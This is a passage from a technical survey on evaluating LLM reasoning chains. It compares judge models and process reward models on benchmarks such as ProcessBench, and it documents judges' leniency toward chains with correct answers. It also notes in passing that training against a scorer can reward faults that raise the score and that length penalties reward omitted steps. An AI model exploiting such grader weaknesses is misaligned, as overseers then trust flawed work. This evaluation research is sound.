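GPT-4 can also misgrade a chain when its own solution is correct. In another problem, a player scores 4 points in the first half of a game and 25% more in the second. The chain and GPT-4's solution both reached 9 points by the same steps, but the experts rated the chain 5 and GPT-4 rated it 1.

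### Being swayed by a right answer

Chain C is particularly risky for a judge that solves the problem first. The judge and the chain both get 18 dollars, so if the judge only compares answers, it will miss the chain's two errors in subtraction and addition.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine reasoning models noticed flaws in solutions to maths problems. They started with sound solutions and introduced flaws that left the answer unchanged. They removed an essential step, shuffled the steps, deleted a premise from the problem that the solution relied on, or made the reasoning circular. The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

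All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems and detected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the flawed solution had the right answer, o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws and GPT-5 detected 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4%. On an easier set of problems, 195 adults in the United States solved 80.8% and detected 74.5% of the flaws in solutions with right answers. The gap between solving and grading was much smaller for the adults than for most of the models.

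In an experiment on open-weight models, the team replaced the internal activations from a valid final answer with those from an invalid one. A substantial share of the verdicts changed, which indicates that the answer itself affects how the models judge the steps.

Some of the flaws are debatable, however. The models did worst on deleted steps, and people were close to chance on those. A grader who can easily fill in a missing step may reasonably give full marks. One circular solution that the team printed uses invented "principles" to establish that a boy has 20 toy trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. But the solution also says that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles, which correctly checks the answer. The measured rates probably include some such debatable cases.

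In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, giving judges the correct answer helped them find errors only when the chain's final answer was wrong. Hiding the chain's answer may not help much either, because a strong model can calculate it.

A separate arithmetic check would catch the error in Chain C, and it may be enough for routine calculations. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, 175 of the 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct answers were calculation slips. The check would not catch a shuffled or circular argument.

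### Leniency towards polished solutions

A proof often has no final number to check, so a judge has to assess the argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judge models with 48 experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs written by models. The experts passed 67.7% of them.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Passed among those the experts failed |
|---|---|---|
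| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is close to the experts' rate partly because its errors cancel out. It passed about 40% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. The figures imply that the experts failed about one in six of the proofs passed by GPT-5.2 Pro, which the team considers the strongest judge.

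Whether the models score too high or too low depends on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored about 0.15 below the experts, probably because experts accept standard steps without a full derivation.

Appearance explains part of the leniency. Two of the judges tended to score proofs higher when they contained more LaTeX, the markup used for typesetting mathematics. The correlations were 0.17 and 0.16, so the amount of LaTeX accounts for less than 3% of the variation in each judge's scores. GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency.

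Gonzalez and colleagues tried two ways to make the judges less lenient. Asking for a strict pass or fail did not help. Using a more demanding rubric, which penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, changed GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts from 0.69 to 0.67. The experts had graded by the less demanding rubric, so that comparison is not entirely fair. But average scores also barely moved (from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro), so the judges seem to have largely ignored the extra requirements.

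Weak judges can be too lenient to be useful. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2 and an F1 of 24.7 on single steps, which imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only 14% of the wrong ones. Inserting a few wrong steps at known positions in the chains would quickly reveal a judge like this.

Judges can also be too harsh. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini underrated long steps and steps near the end of a chain. The largest bias was 43.9 percentage points, for restatements in the last fifth of a chain. A single threshold for all steps would hide these biases, but a user who has human labels for similar chains can measure them by step length and position and correct for them.

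### Unstable grades

SocREval's average correlation with human ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.01 across six wordings of the prompt, and again across six worked examples. Grades for individual chains can still change a lot. Adding the sentence that defines the criterion changed GPT-4's grade for one GSM8K chain from 4 to 2, which matched the experts' grade. It changed the grade for another from 1 to 3, although the experts had given that chain a 1.

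The usual remedy is to run the judge several times and take the most common result. This removes random variation, but not errors that the judge makes every time. When Ospanov and colleagues did this with 16 runs on olympiad proofs, agreement with experts rose by about 5% in relative terms. Their settings kept the runs very similar, which left little variation to average out. Pandit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from 4 to 16 votes by gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning setting, but a single run at the highest setting raised its F1 from 59.7 to 70.9.

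Ospanov and colleagues also propose a more elaborate procedure, MABGrader. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair individual justifications are, over 16 rounds. After trying every grade once, the program chooses the grade with the highest value of

average rating + c × √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the round, n is how often the model has already rated that grade, and c is a constant (0.25 in the main tests). The second term directs attention to grades that the model has rarely examined. Compared with 16 votes using an earlier grading prompt, agreement with experts rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it is not a remedy for reference-free scoring.

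### Favouring the judge's own model family

A judge may give higher grades to text that it or a related model wrote. Recent evidence on reasoning suggests this effect is small. After allowing for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found same-family effects between -0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Sci-Rho* (2026), a science benchmark, reports a simpler check. GPT-5.4 graded its own steps, and then Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same steps. Scores were slightly lower under Gemini in most subjects, and they dropped most in computer science, where the two published scores fell by 4.6 and 9.1 points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro might grade every model more strictly, and finding out would require both judges to grade solutions from both models.

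Pandit and colleagues used such a crossed design. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. That could be favouritism, or those errors may just be hard to find, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Using a judge from another family is a sensible precaution, but if that judge is weaker, it could easily do more harm than the bias it removes.

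### Problems beyond the judge's ability

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) questions whether a model that cannot tell if an answer is right can assess the reasoning behind it. Assessing the reasoning is usually harder because the judge must verify many intermediate steps.

Olympiad proofs are difficult for language models to judge. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Confusing grades 1 and 5 therefore counts sixteen times as much as confusing 1 and 2. The experts' kappa was 0.76. When the judge models had only the problem and the solution, the best of 14 reached 0.53. The test covers 48 solutions to six problems, and every solution had errors inserted on purpose, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one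 is a better judge.

Giving the models a reference solution and a marking scheme raised their kappa by only 0.06 on average, and some smaller models did worse. The benefit may be larger for simpler decisions. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a judge with a reference solution does not need a strong underlying model for pass-or-fail grading.

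In *Hard2Verify*, the ranking of judges roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems. GPT-5 had an F1 of 85.8 on single steps, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 18.4. On most problems, three models labelled their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, which the team interpreted as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But labelling every step "correct" would make the two rates equal, so the result shows only that the models did better than that simple rule.

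When problems are near the limit of a judge's ability, the evidence favors using a stronger model or a longer analysis over adding more votes. Checking whether the judge can solve a sample of the problems is also useful, because failure is a good reason to distrust its verdicts. The results on flawed solutions with right answers show that a judge's verdicts can't be trusted just because it can solve the problems.

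### How well people find errors

The layout of a reasoning chain can affect the human labels that researchers use to test judge models. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to find errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. The original solutions all had correct answers, so the researchers inserted one error into some of them and checked each by hand.

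| Format | False alarms on sound solutions | Errors located | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer with little reasoning | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step chain | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority choice among several chains | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

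Participants located the most errors and raised the fewest false alarms in the plain chain. The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, had more than twice as many false alarms, and participants located only 57.1% of its errors. They picked the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, although it had the highest rate of false alarms.

Each participant checked each format for errors only once. If about half of the solutions were sound, the lowest and highest false-alarm rates would correspond to roughly two and five mistaken reports. The formats differed more in how well participants located errors, but they also varied in length and wording, and only two of them had inserted errors in all three types of task. The participants came from university classes and were not trained annotators.

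Experts' labels can also fail to show whether a judge has checked the steps. In *EngTrace*, whether the final answer was right predicted the experts' overall judgement of soundness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.974. A judge that checked only the answer would therefore have agreed with them nearly all the time. For this reason, *EngTrace* compared evaluators on individual steps and intermediate results instead.

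## Models trained to score each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each reasoning step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a number that training is designed to increase. Unlike a judge model, which gets its criteria from a prompt, a process reward model learns them from a large set of labelled steps, so the meaning of its scores depends on where those labels came from.

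### From a partial chain to a score

Most process reward models are ordinary language models with small changes. Software inserts a marker after each step of the chain. At each marker, the network produces a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, use only the logits for "Yes" and "No":

score = exp(yes logit) / (exp(yes logit) + exp(no logit))

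Logits of 2.1 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No" give a score of 0.75. The model reads from left to right, so its score for the second step of Chain A depends only on the problem and the first two steps. It scores every step in a single pass over the chain, without generating any text.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss for each labelled step, where p is the score and q is the label:

loss = -q × log p - (1 - q) × log(1 - p)

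The loss is lowest when p equals q. The label is 1 if a person marked the step as correct and 0 if they marked it as wrong, but it can also be a fraction.

### Labels from people

For PRM800K, which OpenAI published in 2023, annotators marked each step of model-written solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative. These labels are close to judgements of validity. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that the annotation stops at the first error. Training on PRM800K therefore provides no labelled examples of what follows a mistake, including successful corrections.

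Human labels are also slow to produce. Pandit and colleagues report that labeling the 1,860 steps in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Math-Shepherd, a dataset and model from late 2023, replaces the annotators with repeated sampling. A language model receives the problem and the steps so far, and finishes the solution N times. A program then counts the K continuations that end with the known correct answer:

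label = K / N

If 6 of 8 continuations succeed, the step gets a score of 6/8, or 0.75. A simpler version labels a step as good if any continuation succeeds. Both versions require the correct answer during training, but the trained model can score a chain without it.

The label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, so it measures utility. Pandit and colleagues also criticize such scores because they show whether a step could lead to the right answer but not whether the step is correct. The next table applies the method to the egg problem, with invented counts.

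| Latest step | Is it true? | Successful continuations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A, step 1: 3 + 4 = 7 | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Chain A, step 2: 16 - 7 = 8 | no | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |
| Chain C, step 1: 3 + 4 = 8 | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Chain C, step 2: 16 - 8 = 9 | no | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |

The false second step of Chain C gets the highest possible label. Conversely, a sound first step in a very hard problem gets a low label if the sampling model usually fails to finish the problem.

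Chain C's first step gets some credit because a continuation can correct the error or make a second one that cancels it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) collected 2,017 chains that contained errors. The chains came from four small models, on maths problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and 231 of them (11.5%) still reached the right answer. If every wrong step had an 11.5% chance of a successful continuation, at least one of eight continuations would succeed for 62% of wrong steps, and the simpler rule would label those steps as good. The chance varies between steps, so the true share would be lower.

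Small samples also make the labels noisy. Six successes out of eight are compatible with a true probability anywhere between about 0.41 and 0.93.

### How the labels affect error detection

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, list ProcessBench results for two models with the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but different training labels.

| Training labels | GSM8K: errors located | GSM8K: sound chains passed | Omni-MATH: errors located | Omni-MATH: sound chains passed | Average F1, all four sets |
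|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.6 | 28.9 |
| PRM800K | 52.8 | 94.7 | 27.1 | 87.2 | 55.0 |

The two models perform similarly on grade-school problems. On olympiad problems, the one trained on sampled continuations accepts nearly every sound chain of reasoning but locates only 4% of the errors. The models' training sets contain different solutions, so the difference in labels may not explain the whole gap.

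Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained only on solutions for which two automatic labelling methods, sampled continuations and a judge model, agreed on the location of the error. With the same base model, it reaches 73.5 on ProcessBench, according to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *LSR-Ben*.

It is also possible to derive step labels from final answers without sampling any continuations. The crudest method gives every step the label of the chain's final answer, which would mark all of Chain C as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way scored 35.5 on ProcessBench in the study by Bao and colleagues. Their own method, SPRM, scored 60.0 with the same base model. It works as follows:

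1. A small network learns to predict from the embeddings of the question and the steps whether the chain reached the right answer.
2. The program replaces all the embeddings with blanks and gradually restores them. Each step gets credit for its share of the resulting change in the prediction.
3. The program discards a step's label if blanking out the step by itself suggests the opposite sign.
4. A second label compares the step with similar steps in other chains and records how often those chains succeeded.

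The first two stages alone gave an F1 of 50.2, the consistency check raised it to 55.4, and the comparison with other chains raised it to 60.0. The training solutions came from Math-Shepherd, without its step labels. Sampled continuations therefore seem to leave some of the information in the final answers unused. Similarly, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that labels based on how far a step moves a model towards the correct answer beat sampled-continuation labels on ProcessBench. All of these labels still measure contribution to the answer, so the steps of Chain C could receive credit under any of them.

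### Separate scores for validity and redundancy

A single score cannot show whether a step is wrong or merely unnecessary. ReasonEval, from 2024, separates the two by learning all three of PRM800K's labels. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and a negative step is wrong. The model estimates a probability for each label and computes:

- validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)
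- redundancy = P(neutral)

For "She eats 3 * 7 = 21 eggs a week", the probabilities might be 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The step would score 0.90 for validity and 0.80 for redundancy, so a user could delete it without treating it as a mistake. For "3 + 4 = 8", probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 would give a validity of 0.10 and a redundancy of 0.05. A whole chain has the validity of its least valid step and the redundancy of its most redundant step.

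The validity score isn't designed to detect unnecessary steps, so someone who uses only that score will miss them. This may be why ReasonEval-7B scored only 49.2 on unnecessary steps when Bao and colleagues ran it on PRMBench, compared with 66.0 on contradictions between steps.

### Writing an analysis before the verdict

A model that outputs a score immediately has to do all its checking in one pass of the network. Generative process reward models write out their checks before giving a score. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models of both kinds, some that list a verdict for each step and others that write a rationale before each verdict.

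ThinkPRM and GenPRM, both from 2025, use the second format. ThinkPRM was trained on a small set of model-written analyses whose verdicts matched human labels, which required only about 1% of the labels in PRM800K. GenPRM also writes a short program to check the step and runs it before giving a verdict. For "16 - 7 = 8", the program would return 9. The probability of the verdict can serve as the score, and a user can sample several analyses and average the results.

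GenPRM-7B scores 74.3 on ProcessBench, compared with the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues list for the Qwen model trained directly on PRM800K, but the two models differ in more than the written analysis. Sun and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in the LSR-Ben study by prompting the same models with and without a long analysis. With the analysis, Qwen3-4B rose from 54.1 to 73.6 on ProcessBench and Qwen3-32B rose from 65.9 to 76.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stronger model, gained only one point.

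### Reading later steps and earlier verdicts

Reasoning models often try an idea, notice a problem and go back. For example:

"She uses 3 + 4 = 8 eggs. No, 3 + 4 = 7. She has 16 - 7 = 9 eggs left."

A scorer that reads only as far as the first sentence has to reject it. Whether that sentence should count as the chain's first error is partly a matter of definition, but the final argument does not depend on that sentence. Exploratory steps are difficult to score for the same reason, because a step that looks pointless at first may turn out to be necessary.

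Zhang and colleagues designed GPRM, published in November 2026, for such chains. To judge a step, it reads the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and all the later steps. It then writes four checks:

- whether the step agrees with the earlier steps
- whether the later steps make reasonable use of it
- whether it still serves the original question
- whether its own logic and arithmetic are correct

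GPRM ends with a verdict, which becomes part of its input for the next step.

The team began training with 80,000 solutions to maths problems. A larger model inserted errors into them, carried the effects through to later steps and wrote the analyses. The team then used reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard examples from PRM800K. Because PRM800K's chains stop at the first error, they had a model complete them.

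An ablation, which removes parts of a system to measure their effect, tested GPRM without access to later steps. In this test, GPRM located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With later steps, it named the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to GPRM no longer marking detours as errors. The next table gives the scores for the 4-billion-parameter version before reinforcement learning.

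| Input to GPRM | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| No later steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| No earlier verdicts | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Neither | 57.0 | 66.2 |

Including later steps adds 16 points on ProcessBench but little more than one on PRMBench. If detours fully explained the benefit on ProcessBench, its size would depend on how many of the chains contain them. Later steps may also help by revealing the chain's final answer, which is useful evidence when at least half of the faulty chains end with a wrong one. The ablation may exaggerate the benefit, too. In a related comparison of costs, the team tested the same trained model with and without later steps, so removing them took away an input that the model had learned to rely on.

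GPRM's reinforcement learning stage also lacked completed chains like Chain C, in which an error is followed by the right answer. When the team completed the faulty PRM800K chains, they kept only the continuations with wrong final answers.

### Scoring errors and repairs separately

Gan and colleagues deal with backtracking in a different way. Their method, Reasoning State Propagation, doesn't read later steps. It estimates two probabilities for each step: that the step breaks a valid argument, and that it repairs an invalid one. The score is the probability that the argument is valid at that point:

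valid after the step = valid before × (1 - break) + invalid before × repair

With invented probabilities, the chain that corrects itself would get these scores:

| Step | Break | Repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She uses 3 + 4 = 8 eggs. | 0.90 | not needed | 0.10 |
| No, 3 + 4 = 7. | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82 |
| She has 16 - 7 = 9 eggs left. | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The high break probability marks where the error entered, and the final score of 0.81 indicates that the argument has recovered. A conventional score would have to combine the error and the recovery in one number.

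The repair probabilities are harder to learn. PRM800K has no labels after the first error, so the model learns about repairs mainly from whether complete chains reach the right answer. From Chain C, it would learn that "16 - 8 = 9" is a repair. To reduce this risk, Gan and colleagues took their answer labels from a dataset that a judge model had filtered. Their main results are for search and training, which are less direct evidence of how well the method locates errors.

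### Results on ProcessBench and PRMBench

The next table compares trained scorers with prompted models. The ProcessBench column gives the average F1 over the four problem sets, and the PRMBench column gives the overall score. Most figures come from Zhang and colleagues. ReasonEval's PRMBench score and both SPRM scores come from Bao and colleagues. The ProcessBench scores for the 72-billion-parameter scorer and the last three models come from Sun and colleagues.

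| Model | Date | Type | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 2023 | trained, score only | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 2024 | trained, score only | 41.0 | 59.8 |
| SPRM-Qwen3-4B | 2026 | trained, score only | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 2025 | trained, writes analysis | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| GPRM-14B | November 2026 | trained, writes analysis | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | trained, score only | 78.3 | |
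| GPT-4o | 2024 | prompted | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | prompted | 81.0 | |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | prompted | 80.1 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | prompted | 84.4 | |

GPRM has the highest score in the table on PRMBench, partly because the benchmark counts unnecessary steps as errors. On ProcessBench, four of the five prompted models score higher than every trained scorer. Zhang and colleagues include o1-mini's score of 87.9 in their results table but omit it when they compare GPRM with proprietary models in the text.

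o1-mini may not be the best available judge despite its higher score, which comes from the original ProcessBench study. Sun and colleagues tested the newer models with their own prompt. Llama-3.3-70B, which appears in both studies, scored 58.0 in the first and 52.6 in the second, so the difference in method could account for much of o1-mini's lead. Turning off GPT-5.5's extended reasoning also lowered its score from 80.1 to 72.7.

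Theron tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 ProcessBench solutions from GSM8K and MATH. It located 85 of 100 errors exactly and accepted 97 of 100 error-free solutions, for an F1 of 90.6. It was within one step of the label for 94 of the 100 errors, and some of the near misses may be reasonable disagreements about where the error begins. The model had reference solutions, so this is not a reference-free result. Without references, o1-mini averaged an F1 of 91.1 on the full GSM8K and MATH sets. These two sets may no longer be hard enough to separate strong judges.

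The gap between trained scorers and strong judges is wider on harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, down from 78.3, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The trained scorer's balanced accuracy and F1 on single steps imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct steps but caught only 22% of the wrong ones.

Results for the same scorer can also differ between papers. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 65.1 on PRMBench in the table by Zhang and colleagues, but 43.3 in a new run by Bao and colleagues. Differences of a few points between papers are therefore weak evidence.

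### What a trained scorer adds

If a strong prompted model is available, the main reasons to use a trained scorer are cost and speed. A model that outputs only scores reads the chain once, and many of these models are small enough to run on one graphics card. A search over partial solutions may need hundreds of scores for a single problem. With eight candidates for each of ten steps, for example, the scorer has to assess 80 partial chains. It can score them before any has a final answer.

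Scorers that write an analysis lose much of this advantage. GPRM's 4-billion-parameter version processed about 19,300 tokens per problem and took 17.8 seconds on eight data-centre graphics cards. Reading the later steps added about 10% to the tokens when the chain was already complete, but 72% during a search. In a search, the language model had to finish every candidate solution before GPRM could score the next step.

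Zhang and colleagues report that the extra 10% raises the average over the two benchmarks by 11 points. But the lower average in that comparison, 61.6, matches the version without later steps or earlier verdicts. Removing only the later steps gives an average of 64.0, so the later steps alone add closer to 9 points.

Training can also make a small model a better judge than prompting does. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares a prompted model with a scorer trained from the same base model without human step labels. The trained scorer averaged an F1 of 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the prompted model, and the largest gains were on the two olympiad sets. This helps users who can't send data to an outside provider, although both scores are far below those of the strongest prompted models.

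Having the model state its confidence after each step as it writes takes even less compute, but Theron found this nearly useless for detecting errors. At the first wrong step, the four small models reported average confidence of 95% to 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a chain, the AUROC for telling sound steps from faulty ones was between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.500 is chance.

In the LSR-Ben study, the four best trained scorers overlooked the first error in 53% of faulty chains on average, compared with 27% for the four best prompted models. Sun and colleagues also conclude that prompted models raise more false alarms before the true error (29% against 23%), but most of that difference comes from GPT-5.5, at 42%. The other three average 24%, about the same as the trained scorers. Missing errors is therefore their more consistent weakness, and a chain that passes a trained scorer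 still needs another check when an error would have serious consequences.

### Beyond mathematics

Most training labels come from mathematics, and skill at scoring steps transfers poorly to other subjects. LSR-Ben contains 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, with human labels for the first error.

| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|
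| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B), trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Every model scores lower on LSR-Ben than on ProcessBench, partly because LSR-Ben's solutions average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1, which gives models more chances to pick the wrong step. But the trained maths scorers lose 41 to 47 points, while the two prompted models lose about 20. Broader training helps, since VersaPRM beats the 7-billion-parameter maths scorer on LSR-Ben despite doing much worse on ProcessBench. The four best of the trained scorers were weakest on knowledge errors, such as a false statement about biology, and missed 67% of them.

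Training for a particular field can give a scorer an advantage over a prompted model. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a scorer trained on scientific reasoning with GPT-5-Mini. The two performed similarly on ordinary steps, but GPT-5-Mini did much worse on steps that called a software tool.

Bao and colleagues retrained SPRM on computer programs, treating each function as a step and using unit tests to measure success. When choosing among 32 candidate programs, it picked a working one for 52.1% of problems, compared with 48.6% for a model trained by labelling every step with the final result. The difference is about five of the 134 problems. The test does not show whether the scorer found the faulty function.

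GPRM was trained only on mathematics, but it also located errors in agents' runs. On Agent Error Bench, the 14-billion-parameter version named the earliest critical error in 54% of runs, compared with 28% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt and 45% for GPT-4.1 with a more elaborate debugging procedure. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so this comparison does not show how GPRM compares with current models. *CatchBench* (2026), which uses a different set of failed runs, reports that current models also often miss the decisive mistake. GPT-5.5 named it 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named it 45% to 50% of the time in repeated runs.

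### Scores with a reliability estimate

A score of 0.75 could mean that the model has good evidence for a 75% chance of success, or that it is largely guessing. Ordinary training labels a step with the fraction of sampled continuations that succeed, so 3 out of 4 and 12 out of 16 give the same label, although the second is stronger evidence.

BetaPRM, the model that Li and colleagues propose, keeps it by learning from the counts. For each step it predicts the usual score, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the model is more certain. Together they describe a Beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. Its standard deviation is

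uncertainty = √(μ × (1 - μ) / (κ + 1))

With a score of 0.75, a concentration of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.22, while a concentration of 50 gives 0.06. Training rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the observed number of successes, so it penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than an uncertain one.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on maths problems with images, using four base models. When it chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with an ordinary scorer. A procedure that stopped sampling once one solution was reliably ahead used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always generating 16. Accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons when an ordinary scorer replaced BetaPRM and uncertainty was estimated from that scorer's score alone. Because both the scorer and the uncertainty estimate changed, the difference in accuracy may not be due entirely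 to the estimate.

BetaPRM's scores themselves were no better at finding errors than the ordinary scorer's. On VisualProcessBench, which has human labels for nearly 27,000 steps, its overall F1 was between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher, depending on the base model. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports a somewhat larger gain on the same benchmark. Its model scored 62.2, which is 1.4 points above BetaPRM and 2.4 above an ordinary scorer.

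BetaPRM's reliability estimate is about the chance of reaching the right answer, so a false step such as Chain C's "16 - 8 = 9" could get a high score with high certainty.

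## Choosing, combining and using the scores

No metric detects every kind of fault, so the choice of metric depends on what the scores are for and which errors would do the most harm.

| Purpose | Main errors to find | Suitable method | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a dataset | Repetition and padding | ROSCOE's repetition scores, information gain | Low: small networks on one graphics card | Wrong steps (and it flags some sound chains with repetitive wording) |
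| Auditing a dataset | Wrong calculations | Calculator | Close to zero | Correct equations that don't fit the problem |
| Auditing a dataset | Conflicts with the source | Entailment model | Low | Conflicts that involve several sentences at once |
| Flagging single answers | Missing steps, bad inferences | Strong judge model with a verdict on each step | One long response per chain | Many flaws in chains with right answers |
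| Flagging single answers when errors are costly | Invalid steps in mathematics or formal rules | Logic solver or Lean | High: a model has to translate every step | Steps with no usable translation, errors that the translation corrects |
| Choosing among samples | Steps that lead to a wrong answer | Process reward model combined with voting | One pass over each sample | Right answers from wrong reasoning |
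| Training a model | Wrong steps and wrong answers | Process reward model plus a check of the final answer | Very many scores, regular human checks | Faults that happen to raise the score |

These methods also work in sequence. A calculator and a small scorer can check every chain, and a judge model can read only the chains they flag. This saves money, but the judge never sees the faulty chains that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 60% of the faulty chains and the judge confirms 90% of those, the system catches 54%. Also sending the judge a random sample of unflagged chains gives an estimate of how many faulty chains the first stage misses.

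### Combining the scores of the steps

A metric that scores each step needs a rule for combining the step scores into one score for the chain. The usual rules are the mean, the minimum, the product and the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores.

| Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
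| nineteen at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| three at 0.95, one at 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| twenty at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

The mean lets good steps make up for a bad one. The geometric mean does this less in a short chain, but in a chain of twenty steps it hides a bad step almost as much as the mean does. The minimum depends only on the worst step. The product penalises length, so twenty steps at 0.95 get a lower score than a four-step chain with one doubtful step.

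Multiplying step scores penalizes long chains, which is sometimes right. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole chain is correct, and longer chains have more chances to go wrong. But a scorer trained on sampled continuations estimates at every step the probability that the final answer will be right, so multiplying twenty of its scores counts the same uncertainty twenty times.

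A length penalty also rewards leaving steps out. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this with seven scorers and fixed pools of 32 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem. Zheng deleted a necessary step from one solution, rescored it and put the edited copy into the pool in place of another solution. The selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for every scorer on both problem sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap was similar (9.9 points) after Zheng excluded cases in which the edited copy had replaced the previously selected solution. In the remaining cases, whenever the selection changed, it changed to the edited copy. The gap varied a lot between scorers and was only 1 to 2 points for the Qwen scorer, which could be chance.

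Choosing between the product and the geometric mean had little effect on the accuracy of the final answers. With the Qwen scorer, both rules selected correct answers to 447 of the 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH, the product selected 372 correct answers and the geometric mean 369. However, the two rules selected different solutions for 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems, so a test based on final answers would miss most of the difference between them.

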